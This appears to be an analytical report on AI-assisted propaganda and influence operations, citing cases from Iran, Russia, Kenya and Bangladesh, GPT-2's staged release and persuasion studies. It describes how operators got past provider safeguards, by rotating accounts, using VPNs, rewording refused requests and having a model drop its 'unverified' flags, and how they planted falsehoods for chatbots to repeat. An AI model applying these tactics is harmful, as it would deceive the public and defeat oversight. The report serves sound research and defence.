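# Propaganda, behavioural targeting and economic influence with large language models in state and corporate hands

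## What dual use means for language models and influence

A language model is a computer program that continues or answers text. Developers make one by feeding a very large body of writing through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and tuning them until the network predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. To write a reply, the program computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers and ratings of the model's answers, shapes the model's behaviour, including its tone and which requests it refuses. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a product built on such a model. Many of these products now let the model search the web, run code and operate other software, so a user can delegate a whole task rather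 than only request text.

General-purpose language models are dual use because their ordinary, beneficial abilities also serve harmful ends. In export controls, the term covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Influence requires little beyond a model's ordinary abilities. A hospital that wants immigrant parents to vaccinate their children needs leaflets in several languages, summaries of the parents' worries, a voice they will trust and answers to their objections, and a propaganda office needs the same things for its own audience.

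A harmful request can be almost identical to a commercial one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from Kenya in which a user had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comment from ordinary Kenyans. This is astroturfing, which means disguising a directed campaign as public opinion. The user applied the same template, word for word, to promotions for retail brands. Beneficial persuasion also overlaps with political influence. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discussed research in which evidence-based dialogue with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and other research in which conversational AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. It is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to shift voters'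 preferences and keep its ability to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

### Influence operations, their targets and who runs them

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape beliefs or behaviour, usually while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic treats concealment as typical of such operations, while *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* counts only efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. A state broadcaster that distorts the news under its own name fits only the broader definition. That definition is more practical because a single campaign often mixes open and covert activity. In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, Georgetown University researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein argue that well-resourced states now combine broadcasters, diplomats' accounts and state news sites with networks of fake personas.

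Influence campaigns may target officials, the general public or consumers, and what counts as success differs for each. Officials are few and known by name, and changing one decision can be worth the whole effort. A campaign aimed at the public has to reach many people, most of whom hold no particular power. A campaign aimed at consumers only has to get them to buy something.

States and companies can each use or control language models in more than one way. A state can be a customer of commercial chatbots, as propaganda institutions in Iran and Russia have been, or it can dictate what chatbots inside its borders may answer. A company can sell influence to clients, advertise its own goods, or be the provider, which runs the model and sells access to it. A provider, or a business that builds on the provider's model, can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shape every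 reply and that users normally do not see. Some operators are neither states nor companies. Anthropic's nine influence cases include an exiled opposition movement and a fake-news network run by one person in Bangladesh.

### The steps of a campaign

A campaign gathers data, profiles its audience, writes messages, delivers them, measures the response and adjusts. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) built a simulated social platform around much the same loop and ran it with up to 100,000 artificial agents. He modelled the entire process on the grounds that nobody can identify a coordinated campaign from isolated messages. The simulation recorded changes in "belief variables" that the experimenter had configured, so it tests how a campaign runs but does not estimate how real people would respond.

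Models play a part in planning an influence operation and in every step that follows. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that AI tools help foreign actors plan operations, find audiences and make interference more effective.

At the data-gathering step, a model reduces the work of reading. It can turn thousands of untidy posts in a language the operator does not know into rows of a table, but somebody still has to obtain the posts. Anthropic also described a Chinese government-aligned operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. The operator used separate infrastructure to extract chat messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and other sources, then used Claude to convert them into structured data and profiles.

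Behavioural targeting starts with profiling and uses data on people's traits or past behaviour to choose whom to address and with what message. Microtargeting does this for small groups or single people. One commercial surveillance platform gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and got back each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each guess. In October 2025, guest researchers on a Lawfare podcast described leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, whose more integrated "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. A model makes such sorting fast, but its guesses may be wrong, and a message fitted to the profile may work no better than a good generic one.

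Language models most clearly save labour in writing. The Bangladeshi operator used a script to request 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time from Claude, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. An operation of that size would once have needed a team of writers. The operator still supplied the political line. In the Kenyan case too, the user had decided on the core messages before turning to the chatbot, and wanted it to produce text in volume and in a natural tone.

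Reaching an audience is the bottleneck, because a model does not supply one. A model can write the software that runs fake accounts, and operators also try to game the recommendation algorithms that decide what people see, as The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) noted. But real people must still follow, share or tune in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* described a Russia-linked operation that set up a plausible research institute with ChatGPT's help. The institute had its own papers and index, and listed real experts who had never agreed to appear. The operation's posts reached few people. Anthropic found the same for most of the content it traced, and the widest genuine reach came where state media already had listeners and viewers.

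Language models may partly loosen this limit in one way. Chatbots already have users, and an operator can reach them by planting a falsehood where a chatbot will find it. On October 20, 2026, a probably AI-generated video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This does not show how many voters saw those answers or believed them.

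A model can do the clerical part of measuring the response, such as counting reactions, sorting replies by mood and building a dashboard. But the numbers can be worthless. One vendor's dashboards in Anthropic's report tracked likes and views that the vendor's own fake accounts had generated. Several operators kept files of banned words, approved sources and tricks for evading detection, which the model loaded at each session, so a single correction carried over into all later output. This makes changes easy, but an operator who cannot tell which posts influenced anyone has little basis for deciding what to change.

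### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose someone is selling a used car. A seller who shows the buyer the service record and explains why the engine should last is using persuasion, because the buyer gets reasons and can weigh them. Turning back the odometer is deception, an attempt to make the buyer believe something false. A seller who tells no lies can still manipulate the buyer by dwelling on the afternoon spent answering questions until the buyer feels too guilty to walk away.

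Philosophers disagree about what makes the third case manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good reasons can do that too, so a definition has to add something about the means. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One prominent account, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits much of what happens online but fits the car seller badly, since nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. One possible fix is to require only that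 the manipulator's intention be hidden.

A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or wears down people's judgement instead of informing it. This overlaps with deception, because a lie also bypasses judgement. Whether advertising is manipulative is disputed. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire", but the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power.

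These distinctions matter for language models because a single message can fall on both sides of them. Some of the Kenyan posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Even if their claims about the prices were true and the argument sound, the posts would deceive readers about who was speaking and how many people agreed. A filter that checks only whether statements are true would let them through.

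### Access through a service and open weights

Most people use a language model through a provider's service, which sends their text to a model running on computers the provider controls. The provider can therefore log requests, train the model to refuse some of them, and close accounts. It sees a campaign while the operator is still building it, which social media companies usually do not. It does not see what happens after the material is released, so Anthropic relied on outside researchers, industry data and public reporting to find out.

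Operators can evade this kind of control. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. Others hid their location with virtual private networks or bought access through intermediaries. When Claude refused a request, some reworded it in blander terms and carried on.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, study it, adapt it to a neglected language, or train it further until it no longer refuses any request. No provider sees the prompts, and nobody can recall the files once people have copied them. Under restricted release, the developer instead withholds the weights, delays publication, or limits who may use the model and for what.

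The evidence is also skewed toward models hosted by their providers, because detailed accounts of how operators use models come mostly from providers inspecting their own services. Anthropic, for its part, chose the most notable and novel cases it had found rather than typical ones. An operation that runs open weights privately leaves no logs for a provider to inspect, so these accounts can't establish how common such operations are.

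### Telling output from effect

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed ranking them by how far they spread. *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings in 2020, has six categories.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities across several social media platforms |
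| Four | Beyond social media, with amplification by mainstream media |
| Five | Amplification by high-profile people such as celebrities or political candidates |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale is useful because investigators can apply it immediately, using public posts. Introducing an interview with Nimmo, Brookings said that analysts can gauge an operation's impact without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. This is also the scale's main weakness, because the categories track the routes a message has taken, and a high category does not imply a large readership. Anthropic placed the Kenyan posts in Category One. It placed the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience outside those accounts. Category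 Six mixes calls for violence with actual effects, so an operation can enter it by calling for violence that never happens.

*Towards A New Toolkit* points out that the scale works well for campaigns that need to go viral but poorly for those that do not, such as those that use personas to slowly win trust inside a community. A letter that changes one legislator's mind would hardly register on the scale until a policy changed.

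SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a much stricter test, defining influence as a change in behaviour measured against a counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the campaign. If a town's vote swings after a wave of fake posts, the swing can't be attributed to the posts until someone estimates how the town would have voted without them. Views, shares and network maps are useful only as steps towards that estimate. The standard is right in principle, but few investigators can meet it for a covert campaign because they have to guess its audience and aims.

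*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) states in its summary that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The three nouns in the title can serve as separate tests. Production is what an operator makes, such as articles, personas and websites. Persuasion is a change in what somebody thinks. Power is a change in what happens, such as a vote, a law or a contract. Evidence of production is strong because providers can count it, while evidence of power is the scarcest of the three. Experiments can measure persuasion, but usually among people recruited to read or talk, which removes the problem of reaching an audience.

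A campaign can pass one test without passing the one before. An official may act on faked public anger that persuaded no member of the public. Campaigns can also aim at attention, which none of the three words quite covers. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, reported on a Clemson University study that followed fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and aim instead at what people talk about. By that measure, a story can succeed even if most people who search for it conclude that it is false.

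## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the early forecasts

Researchers forecast automated propaganda before a language model could reliably write a coherent page. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published a year before OpenAI announced its GPT-2 model, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how people might misuse AI over roughly the next five years. Their main argument was that many attacks need skilled labour, which is scarce, so software that does the skilled work should let more people attack, more often and against more targets. In politics, they expected automated fake news and messages aimed at the people most susceptible to them, but they thought it unclear how far political bots succeeded in shaping opinion.

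"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should let the risk of misuse affect what they study, and alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow practices from areas with longer experience of dual use, such as computer security, where organisations have experts attack their systems to find weak points. More kinds of people, from civil society groups to national security experts, should join the discussion.

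A more contentious idea appeared among the topics for further research, where Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings. At the time, the field published nearly everything. Their options included assessing risks before publication, offering access only through a central service, and sharing work only with trusted organisations. They also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served a commercial interest. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, the lead author, soon joined the company.

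### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening in the same style for a page or more. It was crude by current standards. Even on familiar subjects, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

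In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a much smaller version of GPT-2, but not the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was the right one. It knew that other groups could build the same thing, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

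In May, OpenAI turned this into a plan for staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text, and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs; the two bigger versions went to selected partners |
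| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Code, and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised these figures. The final release date comes from the technology news site Synced (2019).

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their largest models. By November, though, others had published models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete test case of staged release. The delay lasted about nine months, and for the last part of that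 time roughly comparable models were available elsewhere.

### What the partners tested

In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation operation would work, so the 72% partly reflects human selection. In a later Cornell survey, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

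OpenAI treated the small gain in credibility from the last increase in model size as a reason to publish the full model. This is an argument from marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The reasoning is sensible, but credibility was an incomplete measure of the harm. An operator also cares how many attempts it takes to get a usable article, and a larger model could save a lot of work even if its best articles were no more believable.

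Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it then produced propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at the University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and others at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise its text after such training.

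OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for a detector working alone. The company had earlier suggested that a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or more. If a platform screened a million posts, of which 10,000 were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, the false alarms would fall to 990.

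OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This was weak reassurance about the full model, which only OpenAI and its partners could use until the day of the report. It was not strong evidence about the smaller versions either, since anyone could run those privately and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

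### The criticism in 2019

Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic specialists in language processing reacted mostly with hostility. They complained that the model was only a bigger version of an earlier one, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that there was no algorithmic leap. But he thought the critics had missed the point, because the hard part of a technology is often showing that something can be done at all.

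He then estimated what secrecy could achieve. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so a rival would need about 80 processors to train it in a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A rival willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

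Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard answered, "Frankly, I don't know." A delay of at least a couple of months would give people time to prepare, much as security researchers privately report a software flaw before they publish it. He did not want AI researchers to treat as normal the equivalent of a zero-day exploit, in which attackers use a flaw before anyone has prepared for it. But a price of $100,000 would shut out small organisations and would not stop a foreign government, which he considered the most likely serious abuser. The people such a government targeted would meanwhile lack the tools to understand or detect its propaganda.

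His estimate of the delay held up well. The sample outputs that OpenAI published in May partly addressed his point about defence, since they let outsiders work on detection without the full model. In November, OpenAI cited detection of GPT-2's text as a reason for releasing the weights.

The online magazine The Gradient published articles for and against releasing the full GPT-2 model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about research "too dangerous to release". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

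MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered staged release and research partnerships worth repeating. But staging has practical limits. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion, a later image generator, leaked 12 days after its hosted release.

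### The 2023 forecast

In January 2023, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University published a much more detailed forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023). The report drew on a workshop of 30 experts held in October 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted the likely changes to influence operations by actors, behaviour and content.

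Forecasters expected cheaper writing to draw more actors into propaganda, and firms that sell propaganda to gain an advantage by automating it. In one early example, a single Harvard medical student used GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's Medicaid health insurance programme. The state had asked for public comments in October 2019, and the student submitted these as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers later could not tell them from comments written by people.

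Goldstein and colleagues expected propagandists' behaviour to change mostly in scale. Operators could test messages on several platforms more cheaply, and might try new tactics such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. The content could change too, because a model could supply the idiom and cultural knowledge that foreign propagandists often lack, and reword the same message endlessly. Investigators had often caught fake accounts because they posted identical text, so the researchers expected propaganda to become harder to discover.

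They backed the prediction about cost with a short calculation. Suppose a person can write *H* posts an hour, or review *R* posts that a model has written, and that a share *p* of the model's posts are good enough to use. An hour of writing yields *H* usable posts, and an hour of reviewing yields *R* × *p*. If the model costs almost nothing to run, it saves money whenever

*R* / *H* > 1 / *p*.

If one post in five is usable, the model pays off once a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Someone who can write 10 posts an hour or review 100 would get 20 usable posts an hour with the model instead of 10. This comparison doesn't depend on the hourly wage, so cheap labour is no reason to avoid the model. But it covers only writing, so an operation that spends most of its money on accounts and on finding an audience would save much less.

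Goldstein and colleagues also listed four points at which somebody could interrupt an operation. The first is when the model is built. Developers could try to make its text easier to detect or make it more truthful, though a truthful model can still produce slanted articles and may be more persuasive than an untruthful one.

Providers that control access to a model can vet their users and limit how much text each one generates. But every provider has a commercial reason to be less strict than its rivals, and a propagandist needs only one lax provider or one good model with open weights. Marketing firms would probably get access anyway because most of their work is legitimate. Restricting a model therefore helps only while it is clearly better for propaganda than the models already publicly available.

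Social media platforms can act at the content dissemination stage. They could ask providers whether suspicious posts match text that a model has produced, or make users prove that they are human, though operators can hire people cheaply to pass such tests. At the last stage, belief formation, schools and others can teach people to check what they read. But people who learn that any account might be a bot may dismiss everyone they disagree with.

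Goldstein and colleagues found no measure that was technically feasible, politically workable, highly effective and free of serious side effects, so they favoured combining several.

### Testing GPT-3 against real propaganda

The forecast depended on a model's text being roughly as persuasive as a propagandist's. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), using GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new articles.

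They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Each person read articles on two topics and rated each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Everyone also rated the claims for the other four topics without reading about them, and these answers served as the control.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
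|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic (control) | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unselected articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original propaganda. One person read the 18 articles and removed two that did not make the intended claim. Separately, the researchers rewrote the prompts in fluent English. After either step, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

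The 52.7% figure warrants more caution because the researchers chose the best article on each topic by how survey respondents had reacted, which a propagandist could not know without running a similar test. Choosing the highest of three scores also favours articles that scored well partly by luck. The originals had no such advantage because there was only one per topic.

The study's main strength is its comparison with real propaganda, since earlier studies had mostly tested whether people found a model's text credible. But respondents gave their opinions in the same survey where they read the articles, so the results do not show how long the effect lasted. Like other persuasion experiments, the survey also did not address how propaganda would reach an audience.

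### Predictions that later events can test

The forecasts of 2018 and 2023 both predicted that influence operations would become cheaper. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same operation's output before and after it adopted a language model. *Generative propaganda* makes this comparison for DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign, and reports that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

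The prediction that there would be more actors is harder to check, because a rising count of known operations may only reflect more investigators looking. Better evidence comes from cases like the Bangladeshi fake-news network, in which one person does work that once took a staff.

The prediction of better text is the easiest to test in an experiment, and GPT-3 had already come close to matching human propagandists. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a study of 697 people who could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. They recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them, with a score of 0.89 against 0.92 for human-written ones. These scores measure only how well people recognised falsehoods, which is one part of resisting propaganda.

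The prediction that operations would become harder to detect is the most difficult to judge, because undetected operations can't be counted. It may also hold for only some operations. Varied wording hides a campaign from a platform that searches for copied text, but an operator who uses a hosted chatbot leaves logs with the provider that a team of human writers would not.

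## State propaganda offices in Iran and Russia using commercial chatbots

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used such logs to describe six operations that they linked to Iran or Russia. The operators used chatbots to write some propaganda in all six, but they also used them for a lot of office work, such as plans, contracts and progress reports. Two of the operations took most of their articles from human writers or other websites.

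### Iranian propaganda institutions

Anthropic banned three accounts and traced each to a different institution. One was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which belongs to the Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance and has a network of cultural attachés. Another was the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in north-eastern Iran, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The last was the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. The attribution is fairly strong because the users told Claude their employers and roles, some documents carried official branding, and public sources confirmed several users' identities.

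The users relied on Claude mainly for planning and administration. It wrote doctrine manuals, campaign plans, systems of personas, timetables for amplifying posts, and databases of targets that named international officials and Iranian opposition figures. For the ICCO it produced ministerial documents, including a nine-part portfolio of influence work abroad and a full organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The ICCO user described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director". All three operations cited the state doctrine of explanatory jihad, which treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty.

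Claude also wrote material for publication. The operators gave it official intelligence bulletins, which it rewrote for particular audiences in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. They planned to work in 20 languages. The user at the Bina Observatory had it write in the voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operation attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. It also produced content attacking the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority.

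People did much of the distribution. The Mashhad command room ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. It paid to promote the results across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic saw IRGC-aligned channels spreading the material to Persian speakers inside the country on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app. Anthropic gave no audience figures, and a plan to publish in 20 languages does not show that anyone abroad read the material.

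Anthropic judged that producing the planning documents would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. That is plausible but only an estimate, and these institutions already had staff. A manual has no effect on the public until someone follows it.

### Russian state newsrooms

Anthropic linked four accounts to Russian state media. The people behind them already had somewhere to publish and used Claude to edit raw material into finished copy.

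A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of a Russian state news agency, gave Claude local news, polling data and social media posts by the opposition. Claude turned them into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, another state agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, so that one claim appeared to have several independent sources. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025.

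A contractor used Claude to write articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español and for a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet gave Claude reports from Russian news agencies, the Defence Ministry and the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), and received on-screen headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for live television. Anthropic confirmed that at least one piece of this material aired. It also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

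In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The published version was more misleading than Claude's draft, so making the model more accurate would not have helped much.

Anthropic could not determine how much of these outlets' total output had passed through Claude. The evidence shows that a few employees and contractors used Claude to do the work of a larger team, but not that the newsrooms depended on it.

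### A radio station in the Central African Republic

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts on 98.9 FM from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking Claude user in Bangui to Politology, a network of political operatives that grew out of Wagner and that Anthropic believes came under the SVR's control in late 2023.

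The user chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into radio scripts, briefings, graphics and social media posts. Most of the content Anthropic sampled praised the country's government and Wagner and attacked France and the local opposition. The station broadcast it every day as the work of Central African journalists, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. The operation also got Russian material onto the national broadcaster by giving places on a Russian training course for foreign journalists in return for airtime.

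Claude also helped manage the staff. It wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user scored employees' articles against political criteria and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. The operation still needed human journalists, but one foreign coordinator could supervise them more closely.

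Beyond propaganda, the user forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry and kept updated files on opposition politicians. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them.

This case has better outside support than most because Anthropic's investigation began with a tip from INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner. In July 2026, INPACT published evidence from subscription invoices that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*).

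### False research centres

The two research centres that OpenAI exposed used much less machine-written text than their link to ChatGPT might suggest. The first was the International Burke Institute, which the Council on Foreign Relations described. It claimed to be based in Israel, and its website borrowed the names of Francis Fukuyama, Noam Chomsky and at least three of the Council's own current and former experts.

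OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the site had copied 34 of 36 articles it linked to its experts. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and hostile reports on Western countries. OpenAI's models had not written any of the articles or reports. Some seemed to be machine translations from a Slavic language, since one called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

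Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to advertise the site. They had it write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute. One operator also generated posts for a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another generated logos for a dozen political Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of what those channels were doing.

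The institute rejected the allegations, according to The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, but could not determine their connection to the operators in Russia. OpenAI therefore has stronger evidence about who promoted the institute than about who ran it.

The second centre, the Social Research Center, appeared to be run by "Mia Clark", an invented person. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, named the operation Dark Clark after her. The centre said that it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. It published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by people in Latin America whom the operators had hired and paid. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and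 Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quoted OpenAI's finding that these employees worked "in good faith" and did not know that Russians were directing them.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

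In one of the internal reports, the operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's regional education authority and emailed schools to request events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

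OpenAI could not establish whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, including a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

### Invented journalists

In the Iranian operation that OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. The Middle East Monitor, a British website, published at least 21 of them under four of the names.

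At least one of these placements did not involve deceiving an editor, because the invented journalist posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm, so the evidence does not establish that it was a state operation.

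Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT helped the Iranians write English that seemed authentic enough for real outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. This fits the 2023 forecast that models would help foreign propagandists write more idiomatically. Linvill said the Russian operators, by contrast, were using AI to save work, which helped get them caught.

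### One website before and after it adopted a model

None of these cases shows what the operators would have produced without a chatbot. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study by Morgan Wack, Linvill and two co-authors, comes closer. It examines DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From September 20, it published rewritten articles, taken mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because one of that day's articles included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

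Other leftover notes showed what the operators had asked for, such as a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO, or a version of events that favoured Republicans. They also had the model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times the baseline. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they took the baseline from the busier period before that to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

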